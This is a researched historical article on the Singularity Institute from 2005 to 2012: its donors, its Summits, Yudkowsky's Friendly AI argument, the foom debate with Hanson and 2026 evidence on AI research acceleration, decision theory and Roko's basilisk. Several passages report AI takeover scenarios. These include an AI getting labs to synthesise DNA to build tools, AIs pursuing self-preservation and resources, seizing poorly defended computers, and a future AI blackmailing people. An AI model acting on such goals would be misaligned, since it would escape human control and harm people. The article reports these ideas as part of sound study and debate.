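# The Singularity Institute in the Bay Area, 2005 to 2012

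## The move to Silicon Valley, Peter Thiel and the first Summits, 2005 to 2008

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American charity concerned with how to build a machine smarter than people without causing disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty, founded it in July 2000 with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he knew from a futurist mailing list, and Sabine Atkins. It began in Atlanta, moved to California in 2005 and changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013.

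The founders meant to build such a machine themselves, and soon. *Yudkowsky* (2005), an encyclopedia entry of the time, says that Yudkowsky and Atkins thought a self-improving AI could be built within a few decades, given enough effort and money. In 2001 they launched a programming language for it, Flare, but shelved it within a year. Speed had been the main concern because Yudkowsky assumed that a much greater intelligence would also see what was right. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he gave up that assumption between 2000 and 2003, when he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

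Most AI programs of those years did one kind of task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work, including designing machines. Slashdot's *Smarter-than-Human Intelligence & The Singularity Summit* (2007) reprinted a 1965 passage by the statistician I. J. Good, who argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Yudkowsky used the term Friendly AI for a very capable AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way as it rewrites itself. He considered an unfriendly AI an existential risk, meaning a risk that humanity goes extinct or that its prospects are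 permanently ruined.

### Why the institute moved, and who paid

In March 2004 the institute hired its second full-time employee, Tyler Emerson, as executive director. Emerson, who had helped organise a futurist conference at Stanford University, ran the institute until early 2009. In February 2005 the institute moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley. Emerson settled in Sunnyvale and Yudkowsky in Santa Clara, and Michael Anissimov, who handled advocacy, followed in August.

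The institute said on its news page that the move should let its staff "stay in better contact with donors" and find team members and collaborators. A footnote in AI Alignment Forum's *The SF Bay Area* preserves this statement. The encyclopedia entry of November 2005 also mentions dozens of donors and supporters living nearby. The move came ten months before the institute's best-known patron began to donate.

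The institute needed money. A three-month fund drive in 2004 had raised $35,000, and at the end of that year the institute held about $32,000. Peter Thiel, who had co-founded PayPal and was the first outside investor in Facebook, offered to match donations up to $100,000. The drive ran from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006 and reached the full amount. Thiel joined the board of advisors six days before it closed. Outsiders credited Emerson with recruiting Thiel. Emerson wrote to the longevity blog Fight Aging! to correct this, saying that Thiel had been drawn partly by the institute's aims and above all by Yudkowsky's work. The blog printed the correction in *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*.

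In May 2007 Thiel backed a larger matching drive of $400,000. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) described its purpose as a long-term research programme on safe, stable self-improving systems. The best public account of the institute's income that year is *SIAI* (2011), in which a prospective donor examined its Form 990s, the annual returns that US charities file with the IRS. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, a total of $323,000. The donor had expected many small gifts from futurism enthusiasts, but found that the institute relied heavily on a few rich men.

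In *'Technology Is at the Center'*, a Reason interview at the 2007 Summit, Thiel called the institute "a group of really smart people working on an important problem". He said he gave to causes with horizons of 20 to 40 years because companies could not wait that long and governments and universities found such work too unconventional. This reasoning applied to neglected research in general, and AI was a modest part of what he spent on it; in 2006 he had pledged $3.5 million in matching funds for anti-ageing research.

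Thiel also did not share the institute's caution. Asked about calls to give up dangerous technologies, he answered that free countries should "just hit the accelerator really hard", since otherwise worse people would get there first. He would not put a probability on the singularity, the expected break in history when machines outthink people. His talk at the same Summit was about how to invest for it. Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* (2017) summarises his thesis that the only real choice is to bet that the singularity succeeds wildly, since nobody could collect on the opposite bet.

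The institute's message on speed was also muddled. In April 2006 a commenter on Fight Aging! named Kip pointed out that its website still gave its mission as "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity". He asked why it would hurry if disaster was the likelier outcome. Emerson replied that some of the site was four or five years out of date and that he was not confident the explosion would go well. But he said someone would probably build a self-improving machine some day, so the institute meant to learn whether Friendly AI was feasible and, if it was, to create it. Kip answered that he understood the institute's intentions somewhat better but still saw a "curious tension" between the pessimism and the enthusiasm. Kip had reason to see it, and the same tension came back when the institute chose a director of research.

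### The Singularity Summits

Emerson worked mainly through a conference, the Singularity Summit, first held on 13 May 2006 in Stanford's Memorial Auditorium, with free entry. Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program hosted it, and the institute was one of several sponsors, along with Thiel's hedge fund and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's website. Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded the press release to a mailing list as *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. The release listed Kurzweil first on the programme, with a forecast that computers would pass the Turing test by 2029. Other speakers included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, the novelist Cory Doctorow and Sebastian Thrun, whose robot car had just won a race across the Mojave Desert.

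More than 1,800 people came and another 1,000 were on the waiting list, according to a blogger quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford* who had worked with Emerson on the event. The count comes from an insider, but nobody seems to have disputed it. The *San Francisco Chronicle* had previewed the day as a "coming-out party" for transhumanism, the movement for using technology to exceed human limits.

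The audience was less convinced than that suggests. Another blogger in the same roundup complained that the speakers with the most "reactionary" views got the loudest applause. The environmental writer Bill McKibben, speaking by video link, objected to the very idea of trying to live for ever. The investor Steve Jurvetson noted in *short attention span theater* (2006) that Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, used his own cartoons to rebut Kurzweil's forecast that people would upload their minds to computers. But Hofstadter also told the audience that scientists had a duty to work out what lay ahead for humanity, and that ignoring the question would be "hugely irresponsible". Emerson quoted him in the next year's publicity.

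A few days before the Summit, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, complained that none of the speakers would argue for government regulation of AI. He named James Hughes, director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, as the obvious person to make that case. In *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard (2006) also interpreted the institute's plan as being the first to create AI, which would be friendly and would "take over the world before governments have time to react". He thought this was very unlikely to happen.

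Hughes did speak at the second Summit, which the institute organised itself and held on 8 and 9 September 2007 at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. A ticket cost $50, which Emerson (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, described as a low price meant to draw a large crowd, but attendance fell. Abate (2007), in *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence*, expected more than 700 people, while Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, put attendance at about 600. The tax return gives the cost as $101,577, so tickets can have covered about a third of it at most, and donors or sponsors had to cover the rest.

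Yudkowsky opened by separating three ideas that people were calling "the Singularity". The novelist Vernor Vinge had said that nobody can foresee a world containing minds greater than ours. Kurzweil held that information technology improves exponentially and that people will advance with it. The third idea, and the one the institute cared about, was Good's feedback loop. Yudkowsky imagined a mind running a million times faster than a human brain, which would do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds.

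Two prominent technologists on the programme rejected the idea that this would happen suddenly. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, pointed out that world economic output had grown at a steady 1.6 percent a year over the past century without accelerating, and that life expectancy had also risen steadily. Kurzweil answered that his forecasts concerned information technology, and that output figures miss how much better products have become. Norvig expected general AI to come from many small gains of a percent or two. According to *Google and Continuous Improvement* (2007), a blogger's report, he foresaw no "rapture" or "big bang". Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist who founded iRobot, called his talk "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event". In a passage transcribed in *The Panasonic Professor* (goatchurch, 2007), he argued that films add one superintelligent machine to the present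 world. The real world will have changed a great deal by the time such a machine exists, and people will have changed with it. Brooks still spoke of "when" such a machine would arrive, not "if".

Their objection challenged the institute's central argument. If progress is gradual and widely shared, people get warnings and can correct mistakes, and a small charity with the right theory has no special leverage.

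Stephen Omohundro, who ran a company called Self-Aware Systems, came much closer to the institute's view. He argued that a self-improving AI would behave like the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks, and would therefore seek efficiency, self-preservation, more resources and new ways of reaching its goals, almost whatever those goals were. Its pursuit of resources would put it in competition with people. He proposed teaching machines our highest values. J. Storrs Hall, an author on machine ethics, preferred to give them something like a conscience and to publish their source code. Hughes raised the possibility that only governments should own dangerous AIs, as with nuclear weapons. Peter Voss, who was building a general AI commercially, incorrectly predicted success "almost certainly in less than 10 years".

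The reporters were fairly kind. Abate began by saying that the fabled intelligence had never arrived, then let Thiel and Emerson explain why it still might. Bailey, who wrote for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, doubted that governments could be trusted with AI or that anyone could stop its development, and concluded that people should support the institute's attempt to build a friendly AI first.

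The third Summit, in San José on 25 October 2008, covered a wider range of subjects than the earlier ones. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists talks by Esther Dyson on personal genomics and Intel's chief technology officer on Moore's law, and a debate between Kurzweil and the sceptical science writer John Horgan. Marshall Brain, founder of the website HowStuffWorks, predicted that robots would take over the work of waitresses, drivers, builders and teachers. The economist James Miller argued that belief in a coming singularity would change behaviour, since people who expected paradise within 20 or 30 years would take great care to live that long. An attendee recorded Brain's and Miller's talks in *the singularity will go mainstream* (2008). None of the titles on MIRI's list for 2008 includes friendly AI, the reason the institute existed. The list also has no talk by Yudkowsky that year, although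 the organisers had advertised him as a speaker in *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)*.

### Yudkowsky's argument in print

By then, the fullest statement of the institute's case was in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited and Oxford University Press published in 2008. Yudkowsky had drafted two chapters for it around 2005. The longer one, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", presents an argument in a series of steps, which are worth considering separately because critics attacked different ones.

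Yudkowsky's "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" begins by warning against anthropomorphism. People predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, which works because human brains share a design that an AI may not have. Human minds are a tiny fraction of possible minds, so nobody can say that AIs in general will be kind or will revolt. Yudkowsky adds that ability does not imply motive. A superintelligence could build enormous cheesecakes, but that does not mean it will. What an AI does with its power depends on its goals, which depend on how people made it.

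Yudkowsky compares the speed of AI self-improvement to the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's behavior depends on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. After n rounds, one fission has led to kⁿ. Fermi's pile reached k = 1.0006, at which the reaction doubles roughly every 1,150 rounds; at 0.9994 it halves over about the same number and dies out. For an AI, k is the number of further improvements it can make as a result of each improvement to itself. If k is below 1, the improvements add up to a finite total, 1/(1 − k), and stop. If k is above 1, the total keeps growing until something else limits it. Researchers might therefore work for decades on systems just under the threshold, see slow progress, and then cross it with one ordinary-looking step, so the pace of their research would not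 have helped them predict how fast an AI could improve itself.

An AI that pulled ahead in this way would not need hands to affect the physical world. In one route Yudkowsky sketches, the AI works out how proteins fold, emails orders for custom DNA to commercial laboratories, and persuades or pays someone to mix the contents of the vials, which assemble into the first of a series of increasingly precise tools. Such an AI could kill people without hating them, because they are made of matter it could use for something else.

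So its goals have to be right beforehand, and Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways of getting them wrong. In a philosophical failure, the designers build what they intended, but what they intended was bad. In a technical failure, the system doesn't do what they intended. He illustrates the second with a probably apocryphal story about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It passed every test but failed in use, because the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

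Yudkowsky then turns to Hibbard's 2001 proposal that machines should learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language and take it as their basic value. He objects that a superintelligence trained on smiles might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that any machine able to do this would recognise human expressions better than people do and would not be fooled by a picture. That answers the particular example, but it leaves open whether the machine would have learned to value what its makers meant, because it could detect smiles more accurately and still value only smiles.

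The chapter ends by comparing remedies according to how many people must cooperate. Some need everyone on Earth, and Yudkowsky dismisses these as hopeless. Others need a majority, such as a law or a treaty, and are possible but slow. A few need only a concentrated effort by a small group, and Friendly AI could be one of these, provided the first AI to cross the threshold gains a decisive lead. Hibbard had described this plan, which was also the justification for a charity with a handful of staff.

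The argument depends on the value of k. The reactor analogy shows that a sudden jump is possible, but not how likely it is. Yudkowsky had no measurement, so he argued that people should prepare for a fast rise because it could happen and would leave no time for repairs. Norvig's growth figures are some evidence against a fast rise, but they describe an economy in which humans did all the inventing. The economist Robin Hanson debated the question with Yudkowsky online in late 2008.

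The companion chapter, "Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks", reviews psychological experiments to explain why even clever people think badly about extinction. In one, researchers asked people how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If people's feelings barely change when the number of birds rises a hundredfold, they will not properly reflect the difference between a disaster and human extinction. Yudkowsky also warns that adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less probable, which was a problem for people who wrote vivid scenarios, as he did.

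### Ben Goertzel and OpenCog

In 2007 the institute named Ben Goertzel, who was already trying to build an AGI, as its director of research. His company, Novamente, planned to raise AI "babies" in virtual worlds such as Second Life, where human players would teach them. His talk at that year's Summit was called "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try". In 2008 the institute made a grant to start OpenCog, an open-source AGI project built on code that Novamente had been writing since 2001 and donated to the project. That summer, Google's Summer of Code, which pays students to work on open-source software, supported 11 interns on OpenCog.

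Yudkowsky's chapter argues that a general AI without a theory of friendliness is likely to be fatal, so publishing the parts for one looks like a strange use of charitable money. The institute's stated mission makes the decision easier to understand. From 2007 its tax returns gave its purpose as developing "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" and fostering a research community around both AGI and Friendly AI. Emerson had written in 2006 that the institute needed skills, contacts and legitimacy before it could hire exceptional researchers. Goertzel brought a doctorate, a team and working code to an organisation whose research until then had mostly been Yudkowsky's writing. Goertzel's title was also broader than his job, since his work for the institute covered only projects related to OpenCog.

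The arrangement depended on Emerson and ended soon after he left in early 2009. Under its new president, Michael Vassar, the institute lost interest in OpenCog, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010. The mission statement changed that year to focus on developing "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, with a research community concerned only with safe AGI. Yudkowsky had long held that the theory must come first because friendliness can't be added to a finished mind. In his view, a project that skips the theory is more dangerous the more likely it is to succeed.

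Goertzel set out his disagreement with the institute in an October 2010 blog essay, "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". The scary idea was that anyone who builds an AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He complained that nobody at the institute had set out a rigorous argument for it, so he reconstructed one himself. In his reconstruction, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would be indifferent to people, human values are so fragile that a rough copy of them would soon drift into something else, and a machine that began to improve itself would quickly pass beyond control. He replied that engineers build minds and bring them up among people rather than picking them at random, and that human values have changed enormously over history without collapsing. He also thought a proof of safety was out of reach for now,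 because a good theory of how AGIs behave would come only from experiments with early, limited ones.

The reply about random minds is weaker than it looks, because the army's neural network wasn't a random mind either. People designed and trained it for a purpose, and it learned something else. Goertzel's argument about method was stronger. Five years after Yudkowsky drafted his chapters, the institute could tell AGI developers that their designs were unsafe, but it had no safe design to show them.

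## Overcoming Bias, the debate with Robin Hanson and LessWrong, 2006 to 2010

Yudkowsky spent much of those five years writing about how people think, as he had long planned to do. In April 2003 he wrote on a superintelligence mailing list that the institute needed an executive director and some extremely bright programmers. Timelines records that he hoped to attract the programmers with a book on the theory and practice of rationality. He thought the first serious mistake in AI might be the last, so he wanted recruits who could notice their errors without waiting for an experiment to fail.

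The economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006. Yudkowsky became its other main author, often posted an essay a day, and finished the essays in April 2009. Readers call them the Sequences because he arranged them in series that build on one another.

Their starting point is that a belief is like a map and is worth having only if it predicts something. Bayes's theorem gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. Yudkowsky had explained the theorem in a 2003 tutorial with a standard medical puzzle. One woman in a hundred at a routine screening has breast cancer. The test detects 80 percent of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6 percent of women without cancer. Out of 10,000 women, 80 with cancer and about 950 without it will test positive, so a woman with a positive result has about a 7.8 percent chance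 of having cancer, though most doctors guess a much higher figure.

Many of the essays describe ways of reasoning badly, such as settling on a conclusion and then collecting reasons for it. Yudkowsky warned in 2007 that learning about biases can make clever people reason worse by giving them new grounds for dismissing arguments they dislike, but he had no measurements showing that his readers avoided this.

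The essays also build towards an argument about AI. Yudkowsky repeats the warning from his 2008 chapter that a powerful mind need not share human aims, and adds that no argument would persuade every possible mind. Human values have many parts, and losing one could ruin the rest. For example, a machine with all of them except boredom might replay a single perfect moment for ever. A reader who accepted each step arrived at the institute's case for Friendly AI. This made the Sequences unusually effective advocacy, but it also made sceptics suspicious, because essays that taught clear thinking ended up recommending their author's own charity.

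In February 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts as the initial content for a new site, LessWrong, where anyone could publish and readers voted contributions up or down. In its review of that year, quoted in Timelines, the institute called the site "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and said that many of its visiting fellows had discovered the institute there.

### The debate with Hanson

Hanson gave Yudkowsky his first large audience but did not accept his conclusion about AI. The two debated it on the blog in November and December 2008, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. MIRI later collected the exchange in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their slang for an intelligence explosion so fast and local that one project overtakes the rest of the world.

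Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose staff have found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. They plan to keep the improvements secret, use each generation of tools to build the next, and emerge only when their costs are so low that they can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He argued that tools have always helped to improve other tools, and that most bursts of mutual improvement soon run out. By his count, at most three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. His examples were humans displacing chimpanzees, farmers displacing hunters, and industry displacing farming.

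The closest real example of an UberTool that Hanson could find was Douglas Engelbart's laboratory. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart then lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more key ideas would have saved the project, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should do better.

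Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop left out the most important part. Better software helped the engineers, but it did not give them better brains for designing the next version. An AI that rewrote its own design would improve the designer itself. He called this "recursivity" and thought it explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. In later posts he pointed to human evolution. Natural selection kept working in much the same way while our ancestors' brains grew about fourfold, and the result was language, science and cities. He saw no sign of diminishing returns in that record.

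Hanson, by contrast, thought intelligence was mostly content, a vast stock of knowledge and specialised skills, with general design principles playing a smaller part. He argued that a single project could not invent all of that, so it would have to trade. He listed factors that help one competitor get far ahead of the others, such as designs that depend on a few crucial choices, and factors that hold it back, such as information leaks and shared standards. He thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier innovations mainly because information had come to leak more easily. Yudkowsky agreed that the factors mattered but expected less sharing between AI projects with different values. He added that an AI might seize poorly defended computers and then defend them against other AIs.

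Hanson did expect another great acceleration. He thought the most likely cause was software copies of human brains, which many competing firms would own and put to work. Shulman replied that such copies might also let one group take control.

### What the answer depends on

A simple growth equation illustrates the disagreement. Suppose an AI's capability, I, grows at the rate dI/dt = c·Iʳ. The constant c sets the starting speed, and r measures the returns to self-improvement, or how much a more capable system speeds up its own progress. The table starts at I = 1 with growth of 10 percent a year.

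| Returns, r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 1.5 | 5.9 years | 4.1 years | 2.9 years |

With r = 1.5 the doublings keep shortening and the formula reaches infinity in year 20. In reality, a limit the formula leaves out, such as the supply of chips or the laws of physics, would stop the growth first. Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI should either stall or grow explosively, because steady growth requires r to be almost exactly 1. Hanson could point out that the world economy also improves its own tools, yet has grown at fairly steady rates for long periods. Yudkowsky again answered that human brains had stayed the same throughout.

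The equation needs a second term to show whether one project can win. Suppose dI/dt = c·Iᵃ·Wᵇ, where I is now one project's capability and W is the stock of innovations it can buy or copy from the others. When all the projects advance together, growth speeds up if a + b is greater than 1. The leader increases its proportional lead only if a alone is greater than 1, so Yudkowsky's argument required a large a. If a is at most 1 but a + b is greater than 1, there can be an explosion in which nobody pulls ahead, which is close to Hanson's forecast of competing brain copies.

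### The evidence since then

In 2017, Yudkowsky and Hanson both treated Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero as a test of their positions. The program surpassed the best human Go players after a few days of playing against itself, with a fairly simple design and no human games to study. Yudkowsky wrote that reality had turned out more extreme than his position. Hanson replied that one powerful tool for one game was little evidence of how many tools general intelligence needs.

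Better evidence on r arrived in late 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

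In a second METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its base models, measuring how badly each predicted a fixed sample of the company's own code. From 2022 the error fell by about 0.022 a year. After a break in the trend in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A feedback loop might produce this pattern, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment thread on LessWrong, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pointed out that the measure also ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

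The blogger nostalgebraist raised a similar doubt about Anthropic. In a recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, he noted that OpenAI's rate of model improvement had also roughly doubled in 2024, when AI agents were still too weak to help much with research. That doubling probably came from large-scale training in step-by-step reasoning, and Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later. A single doubling of speed is compatible with r below 1, whereas an explosion requires continued speed-ups.

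*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the loop into three links, which helps show what r contains. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Davidson concluded that the first link was much stronger than he had thought. He raised his estimate of the second only slightly, because experiments need computing power and a shortage could still hold everything up. He raised his estimate of the third a little more. Overall, he wrote, "It could still go either way." Other informed people are similarly divided. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20 percent, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it at more than 50 percent.

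So far, Hanson has been closer to right about whether one project could outpace the rest of the world. By nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI led the field after its jump, but Anthropic then overtook it. Hanson's emphasis on content also has some support. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of each year's public designs and public text. They found that between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. But they tested this only at small scale, and they counted better methods of choosing text as improvements in data.

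The wider economy has not taken off either. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is under way but think growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 or 5 percent a reasonable baseline. This fits Hanson's view, although ordinary growth figures cannot rule out an UberTool, which would keep its gains to itself until the end. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observed that Anthropic's acceleration is hard to see in its public models and becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

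Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky has changed his position much. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes and disputes a 2023 restatement in which Hanson expected the next economic transition "sometime in the next few centuries", after which the economy might double every few months. That now looks slow for AI, whatever happens to the economy. In an August 2026 debate with the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, Yudkowsky said that controlling superintelligence is beyond the reach of current human institutions, according to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026).

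### Newcomb's problem and timeless decision theory

LessWrong also became a place to work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. The physicist William Newcomb devised the central puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A predictor lets you take one or both of two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes, and it is right 99 percent of the time.

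Taking only the opaque box yields 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, while taking both yields 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Yet causal decision theory, under which an agent considers only what its act will cause, recommends taking both, because the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and either way the second box adds $1,000. Taking only the opaque box is better on average whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 percent.

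Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news, so it favors taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but it gives bad advice in other cases. Suppose a gene causes both a fondness for chewing gum and a fatal throat disease, and chewing gum slightly protects against the disease. Chewing would be bad news because it suggests you have the gene, so the theory may recommend abstaining, even though chewing can only help you.

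Yudkowsky wanted a theory that recommended taking one box in Newcomb's problem and chewing the gum in the chewing-gum problem. In timeless decision theory, which he wrote up in a long paper in 2010, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Newcomb's predictor forecasts your choice by working out what your procedure will do, so the procedure's output determines both your choice and the contents of the box. In the gum problem, the output doesn't affect your genes. By the same reasoning, two identical programs in a prisoner's dilemma should cooperate, since neither can defect alone.

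These cases are less unusual for an AI than for a person, because other agents can copy or read its code. Yudkowsky also argued that an AI using causal decision theory would rewrite itself if it expected to face agents that could predict its choices. Anyone who wants an AI to keep its goals when it modifies itself therefore needs to know which decision theory it would end up using.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, went further in August 2009. Under his updateless decision theory, an agent picks the best policy as judged before it sees any evidence, and sticks to it. Vladimir Nesov had described a case where this differs from timeless decision theory. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor pays you $10,000, provided you are someone who would hand over $100 on heads. The coin lands heads, and the predictor asks for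 the $100. An agent following timeless decision theory takes the result into account and refuses, while one following Dai's theory pays, because the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average.

Defenders of causal decision theory say that Newcomb's predictor merely rewards irrational people, which proves nothing about what is rational. The more damaging objection is that Yudkowsky's theory was unfinished. It requires working out what would follow if a procedure returned a different answer from the one it does. That supposition is a contradiction for a fixed piece of mathematics, and he had no general rule for deciding which other facts should change along with the answer. It is also unclear how similar two programs must be to count as running the same procedure. Dai's theory has the same gap.

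### Roko's basilisk

On 23 July 2010 a LessWrong user named Roko applied this kind of reasoning to charity. He assumed that a future AI acting on humanity's considered wishes would want to have existed sooner, since people die every day that it is delayed. It could not change the past, but people who can predict its policies may respond to them, much as Newcomb's predictor responds to a chooser. Roko suggested that the AI might therefore commit to punishing anyone who had known about existential risk and had not given all their spare income to reduce it. The threat could work only on people who had thought of it, so reading the post seemed to put the reader in danger. He added that the idea had given someone at the institute nightmares. He proposed escaping the threat by gambling on quantum events, so that in some branch of the universe he would become rich enough to pay for everything.

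Readers later named the idea after the basilisk, the monster that kills with a glance. Most think the argument fails. Once the AI exists, punishing people cannot make it exist any sooner, so it would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. Unlike Newcomb's predictor, who can work out what the chooser will do, nobody in 2010 could work out what a particular superintelligence would do, so the AI's real decision had no influence on them. Someone who refuses to give in to blackmail gives a blackmailer no reason to try. And one can just as easily imagine an AI that punishes the people who gave in.

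Yudkowsky replied within hours, partly in capital letters. He called Roko an idiot and wrote that only thinking about such blackmail in detail could give a superintelligence a motive to carry it out. He then deleted the post and its comments and banned the subject for about five years.

In a 2014 Reddit discussion, Yudkowsky said he had never believed that Roko's argument worked, and that he had acted foolishly. He had been shocked that Roko, who thought he had discovered an idea that harmed its readers, had immediately published it. He had also worried that some repaired version might be sound. Such caution is reasonable as a general rule about hazardous information, but his first reply had discussed the blackmail as a real possibility, so outsiders naturally concluded that he believed in it.

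The ban made people more curious about the post. Copies circulated, and the sceptics' site RationalWiki published a long explanation. In 2014 *Slate* ran an article calling it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. An obscure post about quantum gambling became the one thing many people knew about LessWrong. Yudkowsky could not correct the record there without breaking the ban himself.

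### Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality

Yudkowsky's other famous piece of writing from 2010, the novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, was much better publicity. He posted the first chapter on 28 February and continued the novel in instalments until March 2015. In this version Harry's aunt marries an Oxford professor, and Harry arrives at the school of magic with a scientific education. He runs experiments on spells, catches himself explaining away evidence and refuses to accept death as natural. Many chapters teach an idea from the Sequences, but readers can enjoy the plot without having heard of AI.

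The novel brought in money as well as readers. Timelines records that it was the first contact with the institute for several of its larger donors, but gives no names or sums. In LessWrong's reader surveys of the early 2010s, a fifth or more of the respondents said that the novel had led them to the site. The surveys missed people who read the novel but never visited the site, and some of the respondents it led there might have found LessWrong anyway. In 2019 a fund for reducing long-term risks granted $28,000 to give copies of the novel to medallists at mathematics olympiads, the sort of people Yudkowsky had hoped to attract in 2003.

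## Michael Vassar's presidency, the fellows and the rationality camps, 2009 to 2012

The blog and the novel brought the institute readers, and Michael Vassar set out to turn some of them into researchers and donors. He took over from Emerson in early 2009 and announced his presidency on 16 February. Vassar had helped arrange the matching money for the 2007 fund drive. He had degrees in biochemistry and business, had served with the Peace Corps in Kazakhstan, and had just left the online music-licensing firm he had founded. He divided his time between Manhattan and Silicon Valley.

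In MIRI's *Introducing Myself* (2009), Vassar promised to continue the Summit and to produce more research by hiring fellows and giving grants to outside scholars. As an example of a scholar worth supporting, he named Shane Legg, who had written *Machine Super-Intelligence* and won an academic prize from the institute's Canadian branch. Vassar also wanted to survey experts on when advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be.

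In late 2009 the institute also launched The Uncertain Future, an online program that combined a user's guesses about future technology and showed where they clashed. For example, a user might think it 30 percent likely that computers will have enough power to run a copy of a human brain by 2040, but 60 percent likely that someone will be running one by then. The two guesses can't both be right, because the second event requires the first.

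Vassar's ambitions soon went well beyond AI. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed Jasen Murray and other members of the institute's staff and published his notes. They told him that Vassar was planning a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of recognised experts who would make sense of the research on practical but poorly understood subjects such as nutrition. Murray said the group would also run experiments, with promising young scientists working full time without having to teach or apply for grants.

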